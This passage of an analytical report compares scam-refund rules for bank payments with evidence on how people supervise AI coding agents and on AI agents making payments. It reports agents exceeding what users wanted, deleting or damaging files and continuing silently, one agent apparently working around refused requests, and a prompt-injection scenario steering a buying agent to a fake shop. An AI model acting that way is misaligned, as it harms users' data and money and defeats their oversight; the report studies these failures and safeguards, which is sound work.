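Losses rose 19 percent in the rule's first full calendar year, and victims got back about the same share of their losses as in 2023. But Frontier Economics found that losses on Faster Payments were 21 percent, or £73 million a year, lower after the rule than in 2023, and that the share refunded rose from 54 to 65 percent.

UK Finance counts scams by the date the bank closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counts them by the date the customer made the payment. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them, so many of the claims that banks closed in 2025 were for payments made before the rule took effect. UK Finance (2026) replied that counting scams by payment date misses those that victims have yet to discover. Frontier Economics acknowledges this and counted only losses that victims reported within six months.

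Excluding investment scams, UK Finance's total for APP fraud was almost unchanged, at about £352 million in 2023 and £355 million in 2025. That total includes foreign payments, which the rule does not cover and on which personal losses rose from an estimated £21 million to £60 million. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the scams covered by the rule fell, but only weak evidence that APP fraud as a whole did.

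The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that victims got back £316 million in the 18 months to March 2026, or 88 percent of the money in qualifying claims. The 65 percent figure is lower because it also includes many losses that banks did not have to refund.

### Software, delay and people

Machine checks were the most common addition. In the technical report behind its evaluation, Frontier Economics (2026) classified the steps 23 firms said they had taken since April 2023 against outgoing scam payments. Twenty had increased their own automatic monitoring. About twelve had increased contact with customers, eight had begun to pause risky payments, and about eight had set up a new team or hired more staff. These figures count firms, so they don't show how many payments people now review.

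The law had to change before banks could hold suspicious payments for longer. Banks previously had to credit a payment by the end of the next business day, as the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) explains. Since 30 October 2024 they have been able to hold an outgoing payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect dishonesty by someone other than the payer. According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), an unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious, and a bank may hold a payment only for as long as it needs to contact the payer or others, such as the police.

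A bank could refuse the payment, but firms told the Authority that a customer who trusts the fraudster might then send the money through another bank. People are useful here because they can try to change the customer's mind, which bankers call "breaking the spell". Staff can ask how the customer met the payee and what the payee told them to say to the bank. Because a payment takes seconds, the bank has to delay it to make time for this conversation, and the delay may achieve little on its own.

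These employees handle exceptions, and nobody has gone back to reading every payment. One bank in the code used 33 AI models to help choose which payments its staff should discuss with customers. Some firms had replaced simple thresholds based on the amount with software that also considered the customer and the type of scam.

Human checks had also returned in bank branches several years before refunds became compulsory, so making banks bear the losses is not the only way to restore human checks. Under a scheme called the Banking Protocol, branch staff call the police when they suspect a scam. In April 2025, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 came to their branch for another £15,000 while the roofers waited outside in a van. An employee called the police, who arrested the two roofers. UK Finance says the scheme led to 12,034 emergency calls and prevented £58.8 million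 of losses in 2025, or about £4,900 a call.

### Ten seconds in Europe

The European Union required banks to check the payee's name but gave people little time to act on the result. Its instant payments law requires money to arrive within ten seconds, according to Mondaq's *Instant payments regulation* (2024), a law firm's summary. *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) requires the payer's bank to check the name before the customer authorises the transfer. If the name almost matches, the bank shows the customer the correct one.

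A bank that performs this check properly is not liable if the customer ignores the warning and pays the wrong person. If the bank fails to perform the check properly and the money goes to the wrong person as a result, it must refund the customer. This gives banks a strong reason to run the software, but not to telephone a customer who has dismissed a warning. The British rule, by contrast, lets banks choose their checks but makes them pay when those checks fail.

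The law also changed how banks look for people under sanctions. Many banks used to check the payer and payee of every payment against the sanctions lists. This produced many alerts, most of them about innocent people whose names resembled a listed one. Employees had time to investigate an alert on an ordinary transfer but not on an instant payment, which had to be completed within ten seconds, so banks rejected the instant payments their software flagged.

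Hiring more people would not have prevented the delays, because an alert that takes two minutes to clear makes an instant payment miss its ten-second limit by 110 seconds, even if an employee starts on it at once. According to HFW's *SEPA and instant payments sanctions compliance*, banks have been barred since 9 January 2025 from screening the parties to each instant payment against the EU's targeted financial sanctions. They must screen their own customers at least once a day, and immediately after any change to the lists.

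Employees now check the customer rather than each payment. An employee can spend an hour finding out whether a customer is the person named on a sanctions list, and the bank need not repeat the work each time that customer pays someone. This works because a bank can establish in advance whether a customer is on the list. It would be much less useful against scams, because an honest customer with a good record can still be deceived after the check.

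### The American monitoring rules

In 2026, Nacha, the association that writes the rules for the automated clearing house, gave American banks a new duty to monitor payments for fraud but did not make them bear more of the losses. It introduced the requirements in two stages, in March and June. They apply to sending and receiving banks, businesses that send payments, and the companies that process payments for those businesses. Each must have procedures, suited to its own risks, that are reasonably intended to identify fraudulent payments. The banks' procedures must also cover payments that somebody authorised under false pretences.

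The rules do not require a bank to review any payments manually, to examine every payment, or to examine any payment before processing it. The bank must reconsider its procedures at least once a year, but it can leave the monitoring to software.

A credit union like the one in the Studco case now needs a way to spot suspicious deposits. But under the Fourth Circuit's reading of Article 4A, it would still not be liable to the payer if nobody read the warning. If banks hire reviewers to avoid losses, the American rules should lead to more alerts without many more employees to read them.

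Regulators can therefore bring back an automated check by ordering one, regardless of who bears the loss. The British record suggests that banks will go further, and take on the expense of delaying payments and talking to customers, when they have to refund the victims. This evidence covers only one country and about the first year of the refund rule.

### What the industry objected to

Banks and other payment firms objected to the cost. Frontier Economics estimates that the policy costs them an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly for preventing fraud. Total refunds did not change, because losses fell but banks refunded a larger share of them. Subtracting the extra costs from the £73 million fall in losses leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million a year.

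That margin is sensitive to two assumptions. If scams that victims report late fell as much as the others, the benefit rises by £18 million. If the rule caused all of the £39 million growth in foreign scams, the benefit falls by £39 million. With both adjustments, the result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. The costs were also uneven across firms, and at one firm the increase in refunds equalled 2.6 percent of revenue.

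Delays to genuine payments are harder to assess, because firms gave no comparable figures on how many payments they held or how many of those were genuine. One firm said it had frozen more payments than ever, and another worried about stopping a company's payroll. But the number of Faster Payments grew 12 percent in the rule's first year, and the ombudsman who handles customers' complaints reported relatively few about delays. This evidence suggests that the harm was not widespread, but serious harm to a few people could easily have gone undetected.

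The law may also encourage banks to hold too many payments, because they now bear most of the loss from missed scams while customers still bear much of the loss from false alarms. A bank that lets a scam through may have to refund thousands of pounds. If it delays a genuine payment, it owes the customer only the interest and charges that result directly from the delay, not compensation for a missed investment opportunity.

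Some in the industry expected guaranteed refunds to make customers careless. Banks have rejected only 3 percent of claims for lack of care, but this is weak evidence against that prediction, because banks told Frontier Economics that the exception is hard to use even when they think a customer was careless. Low awareness is a better reason to doubt the prediction for now. Only 24 percent of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the policy, and people are unlikely to take more risks because of a refund they have never heard of. This also means the first year cannot show how customers will behave once they know about the policy.

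UK Finance also argues that the wrong companies, or at least too few of them, bear the loss. By its count, 66 percent of cases in 2025 began online, accounting for 32 percent of the money lost. When it shared intelligence with one large platform, the platform detected 30 percent more fraudulent adverts. Banks have an interest in sharing the bill, but the argument follows the same reasoning that justified charging receiving banks. A platform can examine an advert before it deceives anyone, whereas the bank sees only a customer who wants to make a payment.

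## How people supervise AI agents in practice

British banks learn from refund claims which scams got past their checks. Nobody collects similar data for AI agents, so the evidence on how well people supervise them comes from company records, one large experiment, surveys and public reports of accidents. Most of this evidence concerns programmers. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through the company's public interface, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

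### More automatic approval and more interruptions

The same study examined the records of people who started using Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with about 5 percent for new users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops, and the median turn lasts about 45 seconds.

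A user who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing its next request, while a user who has turned off the prompts has to interrupt. This can explain why people who approve less also interrupt more. Suppose that people interrupt 2 percent of turns in sessions with prompts and 17 percent in sessions without them. If 20 percent of sessions have no prompts, the overall rate is 0.2 × 17 + 0.8 × 2, or 5 percent. If 40 percent have none, it is 8 percent. In this invented example, the interruption rate rises nearly as much as it did in the records, without anyone becoming more watchful.

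Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. This is partly reasonable, since people can't interrupt an agent they are ignoring. But the interruptions were mostly about getting the work done. In 32 percent of them the user supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17 percent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The number of interruptions is therefore a poor measure of how many harmful actions people catch.

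The experienced users may also have been different from the start. Reaching 750 sessions in five months takes about five a day, and someone who works that way may always have been impatient with approval prompts. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks too, which need more correction. And because Claude Code asked for approval by default, new users had to change a setting before they could stop approving actions.

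Anthropic studied agents that other companies had built on its models. It found some human involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Both figures are upper limits, because the software that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement when there was none. People seem to be less involved in complex tasks, probably because these have too many steps to approve one at a time.

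### One dangerous command

Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. As with reviewers of online orders, a high approval rate alone does not show that users are careless, because nearly all the requests may be harmless.

To test whether people notice a harmful request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company. The testers worked on a coding project set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

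The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6 percent). The classifier in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers refused. The rest of the table follows from these figures.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
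| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone let 116 commands through. If each command had also needed a tester's approval, 110 would still have got through, so the human check would have added almost nothing. The commands the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch as well. The testers refused 6 of the 116, but would have refused about 17 if they had caught these commands at the same rate as the others.

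Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17 percent of the time. Those who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused it about 5 percent of the time, while the classifier's performance did not change. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized when the command appeared, and the people who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Fatigue also can't be the whole explanation, because about five in six testers failed to refuse the command even early in a session.

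Even if real users stopped dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would stop only about 41 percent of them, less than half the classifier's share. Real users probably would do better, because the testers had no files of their own to lose and a programmer may spot an odd command more easily in a familiar project. The results also favour a product that Anthropic sells.

The classifier looks somewhat weaker at catching mistakes an agent made in real work. In an earlier test, Anthropic collected 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. For instance, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's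 history.

Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode would arguably be a step backwards for someone who approved every action carefully. The later experiment does not contradict this, because it measured what the testers did and not what a careful reviewer could do, but it suggests that such reviewers are rare.

The company also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

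This comparison is much weaker than the experiment. It covered only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, so the percentages depend partly on how many harmless sessions the system flagged. For example, 63 sessions with serious harm in each mode would give a rate of 6.3 percent if the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2.4 percent if it flagged 2,625 auto sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

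### Automatic approval becomes the default

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers, starting with new sessions on 14 August. Users who had already chosen a different default kept it. Large companies and customers who used Claude Code through cloud services still had to turn auto mode on themselves, though Anthropic planned to change that within about a month. On 22 October, it announced that auto mode would become the default for individual and team subscribers in most Claude apps the following week. This second change was likely to reach many people who do not write code.

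The classifier examines only some of the agent's actions. According to Anthropic, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check, partly because programmers can review and undo such edits later. Other actions go to a fast filter unless the user's own rules allow them. In a test on 10,000 actions from the company's own staff, this filter flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions. A slower check of the flagged actions reduced that rate to 0.4 percent.

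People see few of the remaining blocks, because the agent usually tries something else first. Cursor, which makes a competing programming tool, has a similar system whose classifier blocks about 4 percent of the actions it checks, but only about 7 percent of chats include even one interruption for the user. Card companies made a similar change when software began scoring purchases and passing only some of them to a person.

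The new default, auto mode, added a check for many users. In June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts turned off completely. By then, 62 percent of users had at some point turned them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that run programs on a computer. Auto mode ignores a user's standing permissions if they are broad enough to let nearly any command through. Users who had been approving everything in advance therefore got more review, though by software, while those who had been reading the prompts carefully got less human review.

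Anthropic also had commercial reasons for the change. It reports that business users in auto mode complete about 25 percent more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code, though more productive teams may have adopted the mode first. The company also stopped charging most subscribers for the computing the classifier uses, which removed one reason to turn it off. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

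### What programmers say they do

Programmers describe their own behaviour more favourably than the experiment's results suggest. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 who used a variety of agents. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

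Most said their attention depended on the request, and about 77 percent said they looked more closely when an agent wanted to write or delete files or gain wider powers over the computer. If so, they should notice a clearly dangerous command. The testers' results suggest that people overestimate their own care, though practitioners may well be more careful with their own projects than the testers were with somebody else's. The researchers acknowledge that they relied on volunteers' descriptions of their own behaviour, and that people with strong opinions about permissions may have been more likely to take part.

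The interviews help explain why attention fades. One programmer complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a faster tool. Another said that with three hours left before a deadline, they would test the result and ship it without reading anything.

Approval was only one way respondents kept control of agents. In the survey, 69.2 percent said they interrupted, redirected or stopped agents, and 52.3 percent checked the result at the end. Yet 40.2 percent said they let agents run with little monitoring. At least 9 percent must have reported both intervening and monitoring little, so the same person may supervise some tasks closely and others hardly at all.

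Half of the respondents set limits before the agent started, but this may not be safer. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Rules participants wrote in advance stopped less unwanted behaviour than approving each action or leaving the decision to a model. For most rules, participants chose "ask", so they were still prompted to decide, and people explicitly approved most of the unwanted actions.

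A refusal is also not always final. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and carried on with the task. The interviewee could not tell whether it had found an acceptable alternative or a way around the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that users need a way to rule out a whole approach as well as a single action. Auto mode has a similar difficulty, because the user may never learn that it blocked an action.

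### Lost and damaged files

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied cases where supervision had failed. ("YOLO mode" is programmers' slang for letting an agent run without asking permission.) They collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, about agents that had destroyed, damaged or leaked files, or could have. Harm had definitely occurred in 158 of these. The others described security weaknesses, some with a demonstration of how to exploit them.

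The researchers found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, the user had let actions go ahead without prompts. In 31, the prompt had given the user too little information. A few involved both problems.

Reading a prompt more carefully does not help much when the prompt is uninformative. For example, an agent may ask to run a setup script and show only the script's name. The command looks routine, but its effect depends on the code inside the script, so a user could read the whole request and not know that it would delete something.

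The agent software's own safeguards contributed to 218 reports and mistakes by the AI model to 168; people were not the most common cause of trouble. Many of the safeguards matched the text of a command, so an agent that couldn't delete a file with one command could often use another. Anthropic designed its classifier to classify commands by what they would do instead of how they are worded, but the reports are still a reason not to assume that an automatic check will work because the human one did not.

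The reports, like the published bank errors, can't show how often any of this happens, because people rarely write about a bad command they refused. An AI agent also did the first round of labelling for most of the reports, though the researchers reviewed its work by hand.

The public reports show how much the damage varies. Where the outcome was known, 40 percent of cases involved permanent loss, 29 percent took considerable effort to repair, and 31 percent were easy to fix. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of all actions through its public interface were irreversible. The two findings are compatible because the public reports are mostly about things that went badly wrong. Whether a deletion is permanent also depends on whether the user has a backup, which may not be clear from the action alone.

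### Whether supervising makes people worse at it

The testers in Anthropic's experiment might have recovered after a night's sleep. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a more lasting decline is also likely, writing that "oversight degrades the overseer".

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes a problem that arises when a machine takes over most of a job and the human operator is left to watch it and step in when it fails. People stay skilled at a job, and aware of what is going on, by doing it. The more the machine can do, the less practice the operator gets, so a very reliable machine may leave its operator least prepared for the rare failure that needs a person.

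Mitchell and colleagues think this applies strongly to AI agents. The person supervising an agent is usually also its user and has their own work to finish. The agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can study them, so approval becomes a habit. The user also does less of the underlying work and slowly loses the skill needed to judge it, while a beginner may never acquire that skill.

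They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI models on people's reactions. If tired users approve whatever looks confident and is easy to skim, training may make agents' work look more confident and be easier to skim, and users will then examine it even less.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. The fall from 17 to 5 percent in Anthropic's experiment fits the claim about habit, with the reservations already given. The claim about lost skill relies largely on research into other kinds of automation and other uses of AI, including a few early studies of people writing essays with a language model. Mitchell and colleagues' warning about a feedback loop is plausible, but they do not show that the loop has occurred. Anthropic's usage records can't show whether it has either, since even the most experienced users had been using Claude Code for only about five months.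 A better test would follow the same supervisors for several years and occasionally plant errors in the work they review.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that they have to authorise as it works. They say clearer explanations and better records would help but not solve the problem, because somebody still has to read them. In the Salerno survey, 42 percent of respondents said they sometimes skipped or only partly read an agent's reasoning because they were short of time, tired or overwhelmed.

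Decline may not be inevitable, since the exception clerks at Cabot Bank took on more skilled work after automation. But those clerks made decisions all day, whereas a person watching a good agent may go for hours without making one that matters. Several of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose are meant to restore that practice. Users would sometimes do the task without AI, or write down their own view before seeing the agent's. Employers would schedule breaks, move people between tasks and plant known errors to see who catches them.

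*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. If requests exceed it, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. This advice is sensible, but following it gives up some of the speed the organisation bought the agents for, and a manager who sees no accidents may find that hard to justify.

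### From single actions to plans and finished work

A more optimistic view is that people are shifting their attention to where it does more good. Anthropic argues that supervisors must be able to intervene when it matters but don't need to approve every action, so it advises governments against requiring approval of each step. Anthropic sells agents, so this position also serves its commercial interests.

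Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. A plan is easier to judge because it describes the task in ordinary language. It also arrives before the agent has changed anything, so a user who sees that the agent has misunderstood the task can prevent dozens of bad actions with one refusal.

But people reject plans for many reasons, such as preferring a different design, and most rejections may have nothing to do with danger. Anthropic's experiment planted harmful commands in permission prompts, not in plans, so it didn't measure how many harmful plans people would catch. The agent may also depart from a plan after the user has approved it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do.

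People can interrupt an agent only if they are watching it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Few people will watch a screen for that long. The agent can help by stopping to ask a question, and on complex tasks Claude Code does this more often than users interrupt it. This doesn't help when the agent gives no sign that anything is wrong. Zhong and colleagues found that in 68 percent of the file-damage cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened.

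Users can also review an agent's work after it is finished. This is safest if the changes have not yet taken effect. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them, and tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and undid the damage in 8 tasks, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3. On 112 routine tasks, the system required fewer responses from the user without lowering the success rate. It still needs the user's approval before an agent opens a sensitive file, because it cannot undo a leak.

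Software companies already do something similar when they hold new code for review before releasing it. Daws (2026) reports in *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* that manual checks still control what reaches customers. At Google, AI generates 75 percent of new code and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code*. The share was 25 percent in October 2024.

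The growing volume of code is straining this review too. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Forty-five percent said review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47 percent said their organisations relied on AI agents to review the agents' own code. Only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review and so had an interest in finding a bottleneck. Still, the answers suggest that moving human review from single actions to finished work may only postpone the problem of having too much to read.

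## AI agents that make payments

A programmer can reject an AI agent's code before releasing it, but when an agent buys something, the money may be gone before anyone checks the purchase.

Davidovic and Tourpe divide a purchase by an AI agent into three layers. An AI model first interprets what the user wants and looks for a way to get it. Software with fixed rules then decides whether the payment may go ahead, and an ordinary payment system settles it. Because a model can respond differently to identical requests, they want to confine it to the first layer. They offer this as a principle for designers, and real systems need not follow it.

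### A flight within every limit

The purchase starts when the user gives the agent an instruction, such as "find me a cheap flight to Denver on 12 May". The user also approves a stored permission that limits what the agent may do. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the permission could limit the amount, the number of payments, the type of purchase and the payee, and require the agent to go back to the user under certain conditions. In the Agent Payments Protocol, a technical standard from Google, the permission is a digitally signed "mandate" that other companies' software can verify.

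The agent also needs a credential to pay with. Crowdfund Insider's *Mastercard Anticipates Surge in AI Agents Driving Digital Commerce* describes the token that Mastercard's Agent Pay uses in place of the card number. The token works for one user, includes that user's spending rules and leaves a record of what the user intended.

The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* gives the example of an agent that books a flight with a one-hour connection, during which the passenger must clear customs and recheck their bags. The purchase might look like this, with some details invented.

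| Condition | What the user set | What the agent bought |
|---|---|---|
| Price | At most 700 dollars | 640 dollars |
| Seller | One of three airlines | One of the three |
| Date of purchase | By Friday | Thursday |
| Number of purchases | One | One |
| Stops | At most one | One |
| Time between flights | Nothing | One hour |

The software compares the purchase with the permission, finds nothing wrong and lets the payment through. The user learns from the confirmation email that the flight has a connection, and has to dispute the purchase if the airline won't refund the ticket.

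A two-hour minimum layover would have prevented this mistake, but the agent might next book a connection that arrives at one airport and departs from another. Goodwin points out that nobody can specify every contingency, and that an agent may fill the gaps in ways a person would find unreasonable.

### Approving the limits instead of the purchase

The traveller approved a set of limits but not the flight itself, and nobody else approved it either. *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Ashfords, describes this as turning a one-off instruction into an ongoing mandate. Davidovic and Tourpe call the resulting risk the "instruction gap".

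Approving payments in advance predates AI agents. Floor limits pre-approved small card purchases, and customers use standing orders to instruct a bank to pay a fixed amount to the same payee on regular dates.

| | Standing order | Card purchase below a floor limit | Purchase by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in advance | The payee, amount and dates | Any sale under a set amount | Limits on amount, seller and time |
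| Who chooses the seller | Customer | Customer | Agent, within the limits |
| Who chooses the goods | Customer | Customer | Agent |
| Who sees the purchase before payment | Nobody, but all the payments are alike | Customer and shop assistant | Nobody, unless the agent has to ask |

When an AI agent has permission to make payments, the customer may not see a purchase before it is made, because the agent chooses what to buy. A customer who sets up a standing order knows what every later payment will be, and under a floor limit the customer still chose the goods in the shop. An agent's mistakes may also be harder to notice, because they can differ each time, while a wrong standing order repeats the same error every month.

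The permission can be safer than a floor limit in that it can also cap total spending. A floor limit applied to each sale separately, which thieves exploited. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) describes prepaid "AI wallets", from which an agent can spend without further approval until the budget runs out. If the wallet holds 200 dollars, the user can lose no more than that, however many purchases the agent makes.

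Designers can also have the agent ask the buyer to approve some purchases. Davidovic and Tourpe recommend human approval for high-risk or high-value payments, and Goodwin recommends it for unusual sellers and amounts. The formula for cheques gives a rough threshold. Suppose that checking a purchase takes a minute of the user's time, worth 50 cents, that one purchase in 50 wastes all the money spent, and that the user would notice half of the bad ones. If the user bears the whole loss, checking is worthwhile for purchases above 0.50 / (0.02 × 0.5), or 50 dollars. If the user noticed only 13.6 percent of the bad purchases, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused, the threshold would be about 184 dollars.

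Either threshold would have sent the flight to the traveller for approval. But a request showing only the airline and the price would not have helped, because the problem was the connection.

Davidovic and Tourpe also warn that waiting for human approval can leave a company short of cash if its payments depend on one another, and that people may be too slow to respond when many payments go wrong at once. They therefore want ways to interrupt agents automatically, with graduated responses so that one fault doesn't shut down a whole system.

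### Whether anyone authorised the flight

The traveller would probably lose a dispute with an American bank. Goodwin explains that a consumer who gives an agent the credentials for a bank account is presumed to have authorised its transfers, even those the consumer did not intend. A credit card payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. For business payments, Article 4A's rule on security procedures usually favours the bank as well. The user has a stronger case if they had told the bank that they were withdrawing the agent's permission.

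A dispute with the company that provides the agent is much harder to predict. Goodwin expects courts to decide case by case, looking at what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. The traveller could argue that anyone who asks for a flight means one they can catch. The company could reply that the agent met every condition the traveller set.

European lawyers differ on how far existing law accommodates payments by AI agents. Clifford Chance's *Roundtable on Agentic Payments and the Emerging Regulatory Landscape* (2026) finds no legally recognised framework for delegating payment authority to an AI agent, unless the agent has legal personality. Taylor Wessing's *Agentic AI in payments* (2026) is more permissive, arguing that under PSD2, the EU's main payments law, a customer and a payment company can generally agree by contract on how the customer consents to a series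 of payments.

These positions are compatible if the customer gives the consent and the agent only acts on it. The difficulty is then deciding how specific the consent must be. A bank learns much more from "Pay one of these three airlines up to 700 dollars" than from "book me a holiday". Davidovic and Tourpe think the law needs a broader idea of authorisation, based on permissions that have clear limits and that others can verify and audit.

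The answer may also depend on how companies organise the service. Grabowski and Costea, in *Selected European law challenges related to the use of artificial intelligence*, distinguish three arrangements under EU law. The first relies only on a technical protocol, the second involves a licensed payment company, and the third uses contracts to divide the work between the agent's provider and a separate provider of credentials. The second has an advantage for users because a regulator already supervises the company.

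### Proving identity when nobody is there

British and European rules usually require strong customer authentication for electronic payments. The customer must supply two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and something they are (such as a face or fingerprint). An AI agent has no face or fingerprint to supply, and giving it the customer's password would undermine a check meant to confirm that the customer is the one making the payment.

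According to the law firm Ashurst, the authentication requirement applies when an agent starts a payment for someone or sets up a mandate for a seller to take payments later, unless there is an exemption. Freshfields suggests that the customer could authenticate once and the agent could then carry a token proving it, valid only for a limited time and purpose. But no current rule explicitly provides for authentication without a person, so Freshfields advises that firms may need to ask their regulators.

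Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* discusses a similar approach, in which the customer authenticates when first setting up the agent. It also mentions an exemption for "trusted beneficiaries", which are sellers the customer has approved in advance. The exemption could work for the three airlines, but not for an agent that searches the whole internet for the cheapest ticket. This makes the rules easier to satisfy when the agent has fewer sellers to choose from.

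New EU legislation may settle some of this. Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* reports clearer rules on when strong authentication applies, including for payments that sellers initiate. Matheson's *PSD3 and PSR published* described the texts as final in spring 2026 but not yet formally adopted. But even perfect authentication would only prove who gave the permission, and it would have done nothing about the connection.

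### Who pays for the missed connection

US credit card law gives the traveller another way to contest the purchase. Goodwin notes that cardholders can dispute charges for goods or services that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. When such a dispute succeeds, the seller bears the loss in practice. This gives a customer who simply dislikes the agent's choice a reason to claim that the seller did not deliver as agreed. The airline could answer that it sold the ticket the agent ordered. A large seller may be able to pass the risk to the agent's provider by contract, but a small one probably can't.

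In Britain, the sending and receiving banks split the cost of refunding scam victims. Freshfields says banks could face large losses if regulators treated fraud involving agents the same way, and suggests that banks negotiate contracts to share the risk with the agents' developers. The comparison makes sense when a criminal has tricked an agent into paying, but it fits the flight example badly because there was no fraud and the airline's bank had no thief's account to detect.

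Clifford Chance also sees a problem in dividing responsibility among those who control different parts of the process, such as the wallet and the mandate. How responsibility is divided will influence how often agents ask users before buying. Goodwin says that having users review the terms before each purchase would reduce disputes but make the product less attractive. A provider that can leave the loss with travellers or airlines has little reason to require that review.

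People would still review some purchases afterwards. Freshfields notes that in Britain, individuals generally have the right to ask for human review of a fully automated decision. But Mastercard expects agents to simplify disputes by finding the relevant context and confirming what the user intended. If they do, software could handle much of this later review too.

### Why an honest agent can look like a thief

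Fraud software often treats many payment requests in quick succession as a sign of a stolen account. Freshfields points out that an agent can legitimately produce this pattern within seconds. Suppose an agent places three orders with one shop in a minute, from a server the shop has never seen. In the simple scoring model described earlier for online orders, the third order starts at −6, gains 1 for the new device and 2 for being the third in an hour, and ends at −3. That score corresponds to a 4.7 percent chance of fraud, about nineteen times the figure for an order with no warning signs.

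Fraud checks can also miss a fraudulent payment. A criminal might plant text on a web page that persuades an agent to buy from a fake shop. The agent would still have a genuine token and a good history, so a score based on those would indicate low risk. Davidovic and Tourpe warn that fraud models built on human behaviour become ineffective when agents start the payments.

Freshfields suggests giving fraud-detection software more information, including the agent's identity, its past transactions and the user's original instruction. Even then, if travellers report an agent's poor choice of flight as fraud, the software could learn to flag payments by legitimate agents.

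### What the companies announced and what people used

By late 2026 there were many systems for agent payments but few published figures on their use. Visa's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), from July, lists an Agent Score and an Agent Directory for sellers, a framework meant to make agent transactions transparent, and partnerships with OpenAI and Meta. Goodwin writes that Visa requires agent providers to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records.

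*Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reports that Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in live operation by October and expected to double that number within months. Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its financial year but did not disclose how many came from agents. Its chief executive, Ryan McInerney, expected agent transactions to remain "very small" compared with the whole business over the next year. In September, he had said that people were using AI to shop but not yet letting agents control payment (PYMNTS, *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t*, 2026).

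In September 2025, Mastercard said that all its US cardholders would be enabled for Agent Pay by the holiday season, meaning that their cards would work with it whether or not they used it. In *Earnings review*, Mehra (2026), Mastercard's finance chief, reported live transactions around the world and said more than 30 companies were working on a version for payments between machines, but gave no volumes.

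| Company | System | Published evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
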